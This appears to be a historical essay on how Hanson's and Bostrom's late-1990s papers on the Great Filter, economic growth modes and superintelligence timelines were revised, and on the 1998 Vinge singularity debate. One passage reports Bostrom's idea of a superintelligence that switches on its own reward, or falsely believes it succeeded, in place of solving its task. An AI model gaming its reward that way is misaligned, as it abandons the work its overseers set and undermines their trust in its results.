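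Their argument about dates was less one-sided. Clark put the first complex cells between 1.2 and 1.4 billion years ago. Hanson held to 1.8–2.0 billion, when the oceans' iron had finished oxidising and oxygen could build up in the air. If complex cells had needed only oxygen to appear, he reasoned, their appearance was probably not a hard step, and sex, which seemed to have made them spread about 1.1 billion years ago, was a better candidate. The text now online includes this account of the iron and treats sexual reproduction as a separate stage. Clark proposed neither point, but Hanson spelled them out in response to Clark's challenge to his dates. On 21 August Hanson thanked Clark for catching a mix-up between two types of cell and reported on a chapter by the palaeontologist J. William Schopf, which he later cited in the paper.

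Eric Watt Forste contributed a possible hard step and an analogy to Hanson's paper. On 30 August, in *The Great Filter*, Forste (1996) proposed that language might be a large part of the filter, and Hanson's list of hard steps now ends with a possible language step. In early September Forste described himself as the opposite of the drunk who looks for his wallet under the streetlamp, because he kept wanting to place the filter wherever the light was poorest. Hanson told him he really liked the analogy. The paper's conclusion uses it without mentioning Forste, and changes the wallet to keys.

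Bostrom's influence is harder to trace. On 13 August he suggested using the failure of searches for alien signals to estimate how rare technological life is. Hanson called this a good point, "which I have added, citing you". The text now online still treats such failures as good news, but it does not cite Bostrom there or list any of his work in the references. He does appear in the acknowledgements, with Clark, Forste and thirteen others. Either Hanson later removed the citation or he meant only the acknowledgement.

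In another passage, Hanson had written that if some event selected for civilisations with little desire to colonise, stronger tendencies to do so would "eventually be selected back". Bostrom quoted the sentence on 22 August and objected that a very stable society might suppress such tendencies. The sentence now ends with the condition "if variation was still allowed". Hanson appears to have added this in response to Bostrom, though he never said so.

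### The versions that are missing

The list archive preserves the first abstract, the panspermia passage, the seven stages, Bostrom's quotations and the long excerpt of 22 August. It has no complete version of the paper earlier than the one now online, and the first announcement is missing its web address, as is Yudkowsky's. A reader can therefore tell that certain sentences existed by certain dates, but not how many versions there were or what else each one contained.

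Hanson ended the first abstract by writing that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the bleaker our future chances "must be". He later changed this to "probably are". He also broadened the piece from a comment on Mars to a challenge to four disciplines, adding a paragraph which stated that biologists, astronomers, physicists or social scientists must be wrong about something.

The date of the current text is uncertain. Hanson put "Sept. 15, 1998" at the top and "September 15, 1996" at the bottom, beside an e-mail address at the California Institute of Technology, although he was writing from Berkeley by June 1998. None of the references is later than 1996. Most of the text therefore probably dates from the autumn of 1996, and the page doesn't show what, if anything, he changed two years later besides the date. People who cite the paper usually use the 1998 date, as Stafforini's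 online bibliography does.

### A growth paper with a moving forecast

Hanson revised a second paper in much the same way, over a longer period. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) told the list on 5 June that the history of the world economy looked like a series of exponential growth modes, each with its own doubling time. The economy was then doubling every 15 years, but within the next 50 years or so it might move to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years.

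The fullest account of the method is in a later version of the page, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which Hanson marked "First Version 9/11/98, Revised 5/03/00". He started with the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces. De Long had inferred these from population figures, which is reasonable for most of history, when extra production mainly fed more people. Hanson substituted newer population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC and ended up with 54 data points covering two million years.

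He fitted two models. In the first, world product is the sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The first two correspond to hunting and farming and the last to industry, but the 58-year term has no obvious meaning and seems to be there only to smooth the transition. The second model needs just three terms. It combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as

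(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*),

where a high value of *a* makes the switch sudden and a low positive value makes it gradual. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, form. The doubling times are now 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. Farming took over abruptly (*a* = 2.4), as one would expect if it competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry is arriving slowly (*a* = 0.094). Hanson attributed the gap between the model's 6.3 years and the observed 15 to this slow arrival, which he did not expect to pass its midpoint until 2020.

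To forecast the next mode, he assumed it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. Growth had sped up three times before, counting the shift from the growth of animal brains to hunting, by factors of roughly 140 to 250. Dividing 6.3 years by each factor gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought computers that replace most human labour might drive such growth, though he admitted it was hard to see how an economy could grow so fast.

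Three earlier transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and the answer depends on the model. The sum of four exponentials gives anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson preferred the CES model, which fits the data slightly better, with an average error of 1.7 per cent against 1.8. But when he refitted both models using only data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold economic growth by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the CES model predicted only 22-fold. His methods for dating the next transition were even less reliable, and several gave years that had already passed, including 1963, 1976 and 1996.

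In the list thread *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, Finney cited the paper as evidence for a singularity in the next century. Hanson accepted the description "pro-singularity argument" and said his only complaint had been that believers had not explained what the singularity was or argued coherently for it. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) announced a revision on 22 March 2000 and remarked that he "basically" predicted a singularity. A "substantially revised" version followed on 12 April, and others in May and October.

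### "First version" dates and the missing journal

Hanson kept an index of his unpublished papers, *Robin Hanson's Working Papers with Abstracts*, on which he described them as "not yet published, but … essentially complete". He listed "The Great Filter" under "Non Social Science" with the note "first version August 1996", which matches the list archive. The link beside such a date leads to the paper's current version rather than its first. Other entries have only a month and year, and one reads "Aug.? '98", so Hanson was evidently unsure of that date.

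An older copy of Hanson's index at another address shows that a paper's title could change while its date stayed the same. It lists "Disagreements Are About Computation, Not Information", dated May 1997. The later copy has the same abstract and date under the title "For Savvy Bayesian Wannabes, Disagreements Are Not About Information". For "The Great Filter", the abstract in both copies recommends looking for "radio signals, Mars fossils, or dark matter astronomy", while the paper's own page has "signals, fossils, or astronomy".

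The date on the growth paper is misleading in a different way. Hanson gave 11 September 1998 as its first version, but his message of 5 June shows that he had already put an explanation of the same idea at the page's Berkeley address. He may have regarded the June text as a draft, and its forecast was different. In the index's September 1998 abstract, the next doubling time had narrowed to one to two years. In May 2000 it was weeks, and by December, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) wrote of a doubling time in days.

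Later readers have mixed these versions up. Stafforini's bibliography lists the growth paper under 1998 but prints the abstract that mentions days, which makes Hanson's 1998 forecast look far more extreme than it was. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, dates the paper to 2000 and quotes the conclusion that the economy "could see" a dramatic change, although in May 2000 Hanson had written "will likely see".

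Neither paper seems to have appeared in a journal. Both remained on the index of unpublished work, and Stafforini's bibliography lists Hanson's website as the place of publication for "The Great Filter" and classes the growth paper as a report. Bostrom cited Hanson's web page when he borrowed the term "Great Filter" in *Where Are They?*. Hanson could publish in journals in this field, though, and did so in June 1998 with *Is a singularity just around the corner?*. He suggested there that a transition to much faster growth might be roughly a century and a half away, three times as long as the limit he gave the list that month.

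## Nick Bostrom's "How Long Before Superintelligence?" and its postscripts (1997–2008)

Hanson's overwriting of earlier text made it hard to tell what he had forecast and when. Bostrom's revisions to "How Long Before Superintelligence?" are easier to trace. The paper projects the growth of computing power to estimate when machines could outthink people. An early text, Version 1.1, is dated 10 December 1997. Bostrom had rewritten it by October 1998, and between then and March 2008 he added four dated postscripts, leaving the body of the text unchanged.

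Bostrom estimated how much computing a human brain does and when computers would match it. He then argued that neuroscientists might know enough by 2012 for programmers to imitate the brain's methods, and that superintelligence would come soon after human-level AI.

### How much computing a brain does

Bostrom began with the signals that pass between nerve cells. He put the human brain at about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5 × 10³ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. A signal crosses each synapse about 100 times a second on average, and he supposed that it carries five bits. If each bit counts as one operation, the brain performs

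10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Bostrom wrote this as 10¹⁷, a figure he reused in his later simulation argument. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because the brain seems highly redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He also considered raising the figure tenfold, because whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs, and a simulation might therefore have to run in steps of one millisecond instead of ten. He decided against it because he thought the other numbers in his estimate were already too high.

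His lower figure, 10¹⁴, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared part of the nervous system with computer programs that do the same job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview on his own web pages, chose the retina because its function is simple and robot vision programs perform similar operations. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

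10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied 10⁹ by 10⁵ to get 10¹⁴. But he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which implies only that the ratio is above 30,000.

Moravec's decision to scale by volume was recent. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the mid-1980s he had scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Bostrom described the older method, which multiplies the processing capacity of a single neuron by the number of neurons in the brain. With the figures in Moravec's preview, that method would give 10 operations per second for each of the retina's 100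 million neurons, and 10¹² for the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 was already faster than that. Bostrom's lower bound therefore depends on scaling by volume instead of by neuron count, a choice he did not mention.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec offered one independent check. He rated the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, or 1/30 of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support because nobody had measured how much of the brain a chess player uses, so a guess of 1/3 or 1/300 would have been hard to rule out.

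Bostrom had a better reason to trust the retina as a guide. Evolution has probably optimised low-level tasks such as edge detection more thoroughly than abstract thought, so the cortex should be at least as redundant as the retina. If so, 10¹⁴ is not too low.

But the lower figure assumes very efficient programs. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, and Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. The programs would instead have to imitate the combined effect of groups of about a thousand neurons. Bostrom objected that if programmers can learn to write such shortcuts only by first simulating a whole brain neuron by neuron, the shortcuts will arrive too late to bring human-level AI any closer.

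Bostrom thought memory would be less of an obstacle than speed. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. He estimated that a synapse stores about one byte and transmits signals about 100 times a second, so a computer fast enough to simulate every neuron would normally have more than enough memory.

### From computing power to dates

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speed doubles every *D* years, computers reach a target *B* after

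*D* × log₂(*B* / (1.5 × 10¹²)) years.

Bostrom used two doubling times, the eighteen months usually quoted as Moore's law and the twelve months that the latest data suggested. The table compares the dates calculated from these doubling times with the ones he published.

| Target (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
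| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | early 2004 | early 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | spring 2015 | end of 2023 | 2015 and 2024 |

His upper dates fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, so he probably calculated with that and rounded only in the text. The later of his two lower dates is off by only a year.

A bigger question was whether the trend would last that long. Bostrom expected silicon technology to reach its physical limit in about 2007, but computing had already moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits without breaking the trend. Engineers were working on finer ways to print circuits, chips with more layers and new materials such as gallium arsenide. Even so, he thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, which falls between the lower and upper dates. After that, he could say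 only that there was no direct reason to expect the law to fail.

These dates are also for the best supercomputers in the world, which AI researchers could not normally use, so Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to get equally fast machines. Moravec started from the same 10¹⁴ figure but arrived at the 2020s, about twenty years after Bostrom's lower dates. He saw no point in using a $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of humans were available, and he expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

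The lower forecast did well. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, well above Moravec's figure. Supercomputers had doubled in speed about every thirteen months since December 1997, close to the faster of his two rates. Growth later slowed, but the fastest machine still passed 10¹⁷ operations per second on the standard benchmark in 2018 and 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, both within the forecast range of 2015 to 2024.

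### The software argument

Superintelligence would need software as well as fast hardware, and Bostrom wanted a way to create that software without programmers having to understand intelligence in detail. He proposed imitating the brain rather than relying on systems such as CYC, a large store of facts and rules that a team had been entering by hand for more than a decade. An artificial neural network would start with roughly the structure of an infant's cortex and learn from cameras, microphones, touch sensors and robot limbs. Researchers already had the sensors but still needed the brain's learning rules and its initial structure.

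Bostrom thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. One candidate was Hebbian learning, in which a connection's strength changes with the activity of the two neurons it joins. Nobody had explained how this alone could produce everything that people learn, and he expected it to need at least a reward-based supplement. He was sceptical of backpropagation, which adjusts connections by working backwards from errors in a network's output, because it worked well only up to a few thousand neurons and required someone to specify the errors. That judgement now looks wrong, since researchers later used backpropagation to train networks with billions of connections.

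The initial structure worried him more. If each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, neuroscientists would have to decipher every circuit separately. Bostrom gave several reasons to think otherwise:

- In newborn ferrets, researchers replaced the normal input to the auditory cortex with input from the eyes, and that region became sensitive to visual features.
- In people blind from early childhood, the visual cortex can take on the sense of touch while they read Braille.
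- The cortex looks remarkably similar from one region to another, and even from one species to another.
- The changes that set humans apart from other apes took a relatively short time, so evolution cannot have written much detailed content into them.

Bostrom also addressed the awkward fact that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than humans but, as far as anyone could tell, no abstract language. He suggested that the difference might be as small as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, though he thought it more likely that humans had some extra structure, produced by changes in a few basic parameters.

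This evidence supports the view that the brain's starting structure needs relatively little information to specify. It does not show how soon anyone would find that information, because a short specification can be as hard to discover as a long one. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" of about fifteen years, which gives 2012. He pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, and that researchers would soon have better electrodes, scanners and computers. These points are evidence of rapid progress, but not of how much work remained. The guess is much weaker than the hardware forecast, and Bostrom's conclusion depends on both.

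### Why AI had failed before

Sceptics could point out that AI researchers had promised a great deal in the 1960s and delivered little. Bostrom's answer, borrowed from Moravec, was that they had lacked computing power. For about thirty years they had worked on computers that performed around a million instructions per second, roughly the power of an insect's brain, and had achieved roughly insect-level intelligence. Faster machines existed, but the field's funding fell as fast as computers became cheaper. On this view, the slow progress is not evidence of what AI could do with enough computing power.

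Hanson criticized the argument on 18 March 1998 in comments that now accompany Moravec's article. He argued that progress had followed computer speed in areas such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought speed was the obstacle there. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought were limited by how much a program knows, and if they were right, faster machines would not have helped much. Hanson also asked whose computer was supposed to matter, because if progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else.

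Moravec replied the same day. He argued that giving 99 per cent of the field's equipment to the remaining 1 per cent would make each machine a hundred times as powerful, worth about seven years of progress, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90 per cent. He also said he had tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, and never got more than twice the power of the workstation on his desk. He answered the objection about knowledge by saying that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires enormous amounts of both speed and accumulated knowledge.

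That last reply concedes part of Hanson's point. If a program also needs vast knowledge, then AI lacked more than hardware, and better hardware would not guarantee progress. Bostrom knew the article and recommended it to the Extropians list on 23 March in *ANNOUNCEMENT* (Bostrom, 1998), saying that it had appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*. In the text of his own paper now online, he attributes the stagnation to hardware and does not address Hanson's objection.

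### What changed after Version 1.1

A copy of Version 1.1 survives on someone else's website, without the web addresses in its references. Bostrom's own site has a rewritten version. Its hardware forecast is nearly unchanged, with the same brain estimates, supercomputer and ranges of dates, but most of the other sections are longer and some of the claims are more cautious.

| Subject | Version 1.1 | Current page |
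|---|---|---|
| Hebbian learning | "perfectly scaleable" | May scale better than backpropagation |
| Effect of raising the upper brain estimate tenfold | Adds three years | Adds three to five years |
| Causes of AI's stagnation | "are being removed" | "no longer present" |
| Moravec's remark that computer power per dollar "fell" | Quoted as it stood | Corrected in brackets to "rose" |
| Nanotechnology in the conclusion | Would most likely lead quickly to superintelligence | Absent |
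| Condition under which people will certainly build superior intellects | A guarantee of "perpetual obedience" | A guarantee that they will never harm human beings |

The correction about the number of years is right. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, which is a little over three years at the fast rate and five at the slow one.

The most interesting change is the new condition, because obedience and harmlessness are different requirements. A machine could disobey its owner without hurting anyone, or do great harm on its owner's orders. Bostrom still mentions obedience in the section on demand, where he now calls it contentious whether programmers can guarantee "perpetual obedience and subservience, or at least non-harmfulness". He evidently thought harmlessness was easier to secure. In both versions he then predicts that people will probably build the machines even without such a guarantee.

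Bostrom said little in the paper about how anyone might provide a guarantee, but he discussed a related difficulty in "Predictions from Philosophy?", an essay he was revising over the same months. He imagined a superintelligence that completely understands and controls its own workings. If its designers reward it with pleasure for solving a physics problem, it will notice that it can switch on the pleasure and ignore the problem. He concluded that such a machine needs a goal outside itself. If it wants the problem solved, it gains nothing by making itself feel pleased or believe falsely that it has succeeded. He added that designers could make it value leaving its own motives alone. These measures address the risk that a machine will abandon its task, but they don't ensure that the task is harmless.

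In Version 1.1, Bostrom (1997) called artificial minds "artilects", short for "artificial intellects", and wrote of a possible "artilect revolution". He also passed on a prediction by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis that the dispute over such machines might end in a major war between "cosmists", who want to build them, and "terras", who want to stop them. Bostrom removed both the term and the prediction from the current page, where he cites de Garis only on hardware that can tolerate errors. He had first written that artilects might endanger the continued existence of the human species, but he changed this to say that superintelligence "might be seen to pose a threat" to humanity's supremacy and even its survival. The revised text sounds more like an academic paper and less like the mailing list. Bostrom may have made these changes with a journal in mind, but he gave no reason for them.

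Bostrom used much of the new material to answer questions a critical reader could have asked. He added the paragraph that excludes companies and the scientific community from the definition of superintelligence. In the section on the brain, he added the passage on whales and dolphins and cited a 1997 review in which Quartz and Sejnowski argue that the developing cortex has few task-specific structures.

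He also explained more fully why superintelligence should follow human-level AI. In Version 1.1 he had relied on AIs helping to build better AIs, and on the possibility of copying skills from one machine to another. The current page adds a simpler argument. Even if nobody improves the software, an AI moved to hardware twice as fast will think twice as fast. After a few such upgrades it is a weak superintelligence, with roughly human abilities at a much higher speed. This argument requires only continued growth in computing power, but it doesn't extend to strong superintelligence. Bostrom had explained the difference between the two kinds to the Extropians list in August 1998, which fits the page's stated revision date of 25 October 1998.

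Readers can see from that date that he revised the text, but like Hanson, he did not mark any of the changes. Without the copy of Version 1.1, nobody could tell from the page that obedience had once been the condition.

### The journal versions and the people who helped

The paper appeared in 1998 in the *International Journal of Futures Studies* (volume 2), and *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* reprinted it in 2006 (volume 5, pages 11–30). The web page is dated 1997, so people cite the paper under three different years. In the abstract on the reprint publisher's site, Bostrom still predicted superhuman AI within the first third of "the next century", although that century had begun by 2006.

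Bostrom thanked several people for comments on earlier versions, especially Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, Carl Feynman, Anders Sandberg and Peter McCluskey. Finney and Hanson were active on the Extropians list, where Bostrom had commented on drafts of Hanson's "The Great Filter". The list archive makes it possible to match changes in Hanson's paper to the readers who suggested them, but Bostrom did not record who suggested what, so the same cannot be done for his.

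### Four postscripts

When Bostrom revised the paper in October 1998, he left the supercomputer of December 1997 in the text and added news of a faster one in a postscript. The US Department of Energy had ordered an $85 million machine from IBM, for delivery in 2000, that would perform 10¹³ operations per second. In the body of the paper he had mentioned an order for a $94 million machine that would perform 3 × 10¹² operations per second, so the new one offered nearly four times as much computing per dollar. He thought this was in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead of it. He also welcomed a new way of stacking chips on top of each other, which allows more connections between them and might suit artificial neural networks.

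The second postscript, of 28 August 2000, is the most optimistic. IBM expected to finish Blue Gene, a computer that would exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second, around 2005. At the twelve-month doubling rate, supercomputers would not have reached that speed until 2007. Because Blue Gene would get its power from using many processors at once, Bostrom recommended measuring progress by how much computing a fixed sum such as $100 million can buy, rather than by the speed of individual processors. He had already suggested a similar measure in a note to Version 1.1.

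By the third postscript, dated 30 October 2005, the record was 2.6 × 10¹⁴, about a quarter of the speed Bostrom had said IBM was promising. The original forecast had still come true, and he noted that supercomputers had passed Moravec's figure. A separate estimate, based on programs that reproduce the early stages of hearing, also gave about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A supercomputer had reached that power without any "dramatic breakthrough" in general AI, so a lack of hardware could no longer be the only obstacle, at least on the lower estimate.

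Bostrom also described Blue Brain, a new Swiss project with IBM to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in great detail, which would need 22.8 × 10¹² operations per second. He put the requirement for a whole brain at about 2 × 10¹⁹, a hundred times his original upper estimate. That figure is consistent with a brain of 10¹⁰ neurons. With the 10¹¹ neurons used in the body of the paper, the same calculation gives 2.3 × 10²⁰. Bostrom thought success would provide hard evidence of an upper limit on the computing power needed for human intelligence, because the project simulated neurons in far more detail than he expected to be necessary. Starting from the 2005 record, supercomputers would reach 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second between 2022 and 2030, depending on which of his two doubling rates is used.

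Bostrom had cut nanotechnology from the conclusion, but here he brought it back as a possible route to uploading human minds. An upload running on fast hardware would be a weak superintelligence, and engineers might then improve its structure to make a strong one.

Bostrom admitted in 2005 that he could rewrite much of the paper to reflect eight years of new information. Leaving it alone made it more useful as a record, because readers can see what he expected in 1997 and in 2000 and how both forecasts turned out. If he had overwritten the page, the overestimate for Blue Gene would probably have disappeared. The drawback is that the corrections come at the end, so someone who reads only the abstract, or finds it reproduced elsewhere, sees the 1997 claim without them.

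### Was the last postscript a clarification?

In the fourth postscript, of 12 March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" in that abstract deliberately. He was outlining the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the century, and did not mean to deny that someone could also outline a case against it. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50 per cent, but he still thought people should take the possibility seriously.

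The wording of Version 1.1 supports Bostrom. Its abstract already describes an attempt "to outline the case for believing" that superhuman AI will arrive in that period, so he did not add the qualification after the forecast began to look doubtful. The paper also gives no overall probability. He called it likely that the hardware would exist by 2025, but only "not implausible" that researchers would understand the brain well enough within fifteen years.

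His own slowest assumptions also give a date after 2033. If supercomputers reach the upper estimate in 2024 and AI laboratories wait ten years for similar machines, human-level AI arrives in about 2034. Making it eight times as fast would take three more doublings at eighteen months each, which brings the date to late 2038. Readers could have worked out from these figures in 1998 that the abstract did not describe a deadline.

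But an ordinary reader had good reason to take the paper as a prediction. The title is a question about how long superintelligence will take, and Bostrom answered objections throughout without setting out the opposing case. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history of early ideas about AI risk, lukeprog (2012) still cited the paper as an attempt to predict when AI would arrive.

In "Predictions from Philosophy?", Bostrom gave superintelligence a better than even chance within 40 years, "possibly much sooner". He last modified that essay in September 1998, so the 40 years end in 2037 or 2038, depending on when he wrote the sentence. This is compatible with the postscript, since he could have put the chance slightly below a half for 2033 and slightly above it a few years later. He may instead have become more doubtful during a decade in which, as he wrote in 2008, no major breakthrough had occurred.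 The postscript clarifies what he had argued in the paper, but it gives his own probability only as of 2008.

Bostrom used the same formula for a weaker claim in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), where he outlined the case for thinking that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear" within half a century. *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his reply to critics of that article, restated the claim as a "substantial probability" that machines would outsmart humans within 50 years. Someone could accept that and still think it more likely that they would not.

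## The 1998 web discussion of Vernor Vinge's singularity

Hanson and Bostrom had improved their papers with comments from readers who wrote to them about their web pages. In the summer of 1998 Hanson organised criticism more deliberately, this time of Vinge's writings on the singularity.

### From invitation to publication

On 17 August, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each. Thirteen had done so, and their comments were already on his web pages at Berkeley. Vinge was due to finish his replies by 1 September, after which anyone could join a two-week discussion on the list. The discussion ran from 6 to 20 September, and Hanson then chose 15 messages for a page of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). On 4 November, Chislenko (1998), one of the 13 commenters, announced that the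 web magazine *Extropy Online* had published the comments, the replies and a selection from the list.

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people Hanson invited, including himself. I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian were invited but did not comment. The best-known AI researchers were therefore absent, and Hanson was the only economist to take part. The commenters included three science-fiction writers (Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick) and the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen. Most of the other commenters were regulars on the Extropians list.

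The procedure resembled journal refereeing in some ways and reversed it in others.

| Stage | The 1998 discussion | A refereed journal |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing critics | Hanson invited 34 people and published their names | An editor picks a few referees, usually anonymous |
| Criticism | 13 signed comments on a public page | Reports that normally only the editor and author see |
| Author's answer | Vinge replied to all 13 in public | The author replies to the editor |
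| Further argument | Anyone on the list, for two weeks | Rare, apart from letters after publication |
| Effect on the text | None, since the essay was already five years old | The author revises or the editor rejects |
| Record | Comments, replies and 15 messages, with the rest in the list archive | Usually the article alone |

Open peer commentary is a closer parallel in academic publishing. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that Harnad founded in 1978, prints an article together with signed comments and the author's response. But referees accept the article before others comment on it, whereas nobody in 1998 had to decide whether Vinge's essay was good enough to publish.

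Hanson was also more involved than a journal editor should be. He wrote one of the comments and argued on the list, where he said he was writing a 7 September message in his "participant hat". Four of the 15 messages he selected are his own, and no one else has more than two. He included his 11 September complaint that people were not discussing Vinge's concept, but left out both of the replies Yudkowsky sent that day. Those replies survive only because the list had a public archive by then.

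### What "unknowable" meant

Vinge had described the singularity as an "opaque wall across the future", beyond which things are "completely unknowable". He thought people would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly, while people can and already have several sciences of mind to help them. He expected the future to fade into a "fog of possibilities", as it always had. He also disliked the effect of the word "unknowable" on conversations. Many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to think past the singularity, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

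Bostrom wanted to keep unpredictability out of the definition of the singularity. He argued that if nobody could know anything about the world afterward, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He thought people could predict a good deal from the superintelligence's values, which its creators could influence. Great intelligence would not make it trade those values for worthier ones. It might try to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a machine.

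On the list, Hal Finney reconsidered the comparison with lower animals. Insects don't understand people, but their instincts contain a crude model of the world that includes people. Butterflies avoid large animals, which works well enough when the animal is a human with a net. By analogy, we might predict the aspects of posthuman behaviour that our concepts can describe, but miss nearly everything else.

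Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. Over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. He could imagine a mind whose top level was not much deeper than a human's but which drew on a far more complicated unconscious. From outside, it would look like a person with extraordinary intuition. He was willing to defend the claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress, and harder to know about. Hanson told the list on 7 September that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. Hanson's reading was generous, because Vinge had said in the same reply that his intuition still supported the strong version.

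### Processor speed and progress

Hanson now thought the central issue was timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants could become unimaginable to us if they kept improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge expected superhuman machines within decades, and a comparable transformation within a few years of their arrival.

Vinge argued by analogy with the past. Natural selection tests changes on living animals, which is slow. People can simulate outcomes in their heads, and so adapt several orders of magnitude faster. Vinge expected computers to run such simulations faster still, so he thought the next speed-up might look nearly vertical to us. Hanson summarized this as the claim that progress speeds up with the processors involved, and raised two objections. Economic growth had accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth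 century, though human brains ran at the same speed throughout. During the twentieth century, computers became enormously faster, but growth hardly accelerated.

Finney suggested there might be a threshold. He said computers still supplied a tiny share of the world's thinking power, but on current trends they would supply most of it within a few decades, and their simulations would be larger, faster and more detailed. Hanson answered that even if total computing power drove the economy and kept growing at its present rate, the economy would double only about every two years. That would be very fast by historical standards, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

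A threshold is compatible with both of Hanson's historical objections. If computers make little difference until they dominate, slow growth in the twentieth century doesn't count against Vinge's view, but nothing in that century supports it.

In his written comment Hanson had also criticised a popular version of the argument, in which an engineer keeps redesigning itself to be 1 per cent smarter. Suppose the first improvement takes a time *T*, each improvement lets the engineer do the next one 1 per cent faster, and the task never gets harder. The total time is then

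*T* × (1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + …) = 101*T*,

so its intelligence becomes infinite after 101 times as long as the first improvement took. If each improvement is also 1 per cent harder than the last, every step takes *T*, and intelligence grows exponentially without ever becoming infinite. If the difficulty rises faster than that, the growth rate falls.

Hanson expected self-improvement to get harder over time, because people make the easiest improvements first. For example, schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers gain less from each additional year of practice. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating, and better software had made chip designers much more capable without shortening the doubling time of Moore's law. These examples show that self-improvement often gets harder, but they leave open what would happen to a machine that could rewrite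 itself, since students and factory workers cannot redesign their own brains.

On 18 September Hanson discussed Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity", which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He could not tell whether Yudkowsky thought the pace of hardware progress depended on all human thinking or only on that of hardware researchers, and he doubted both. The human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computers improved. If the number of hardware researchers doubled the next year, he did not expect hardware's doubling time to halve.

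Yudkowsky replied that the passage was meant to illustrate positive feedback, not to be a technical argument. He believed in the singularity because he thought he could bring it about himself. With as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, and the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He gave Hanson no way to check these estimates.

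Hanson's quotation also preserves part of the essay as it stood that month. In it, computers reach human equivalence "at around 2035", whereas the copy Papworth quoted in 2005 gives 2021. The passage Hanson quoted assumes that computer speed doubles every couple of years. With the brain and computer estimates from November 1996, changing the doubling time from eighteen months to two years moves the date only to about 2030, so Yudkowsky must also have used other figures or rounded freely.

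### Max More's objection

More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and whether it would then transform the world within weeks.

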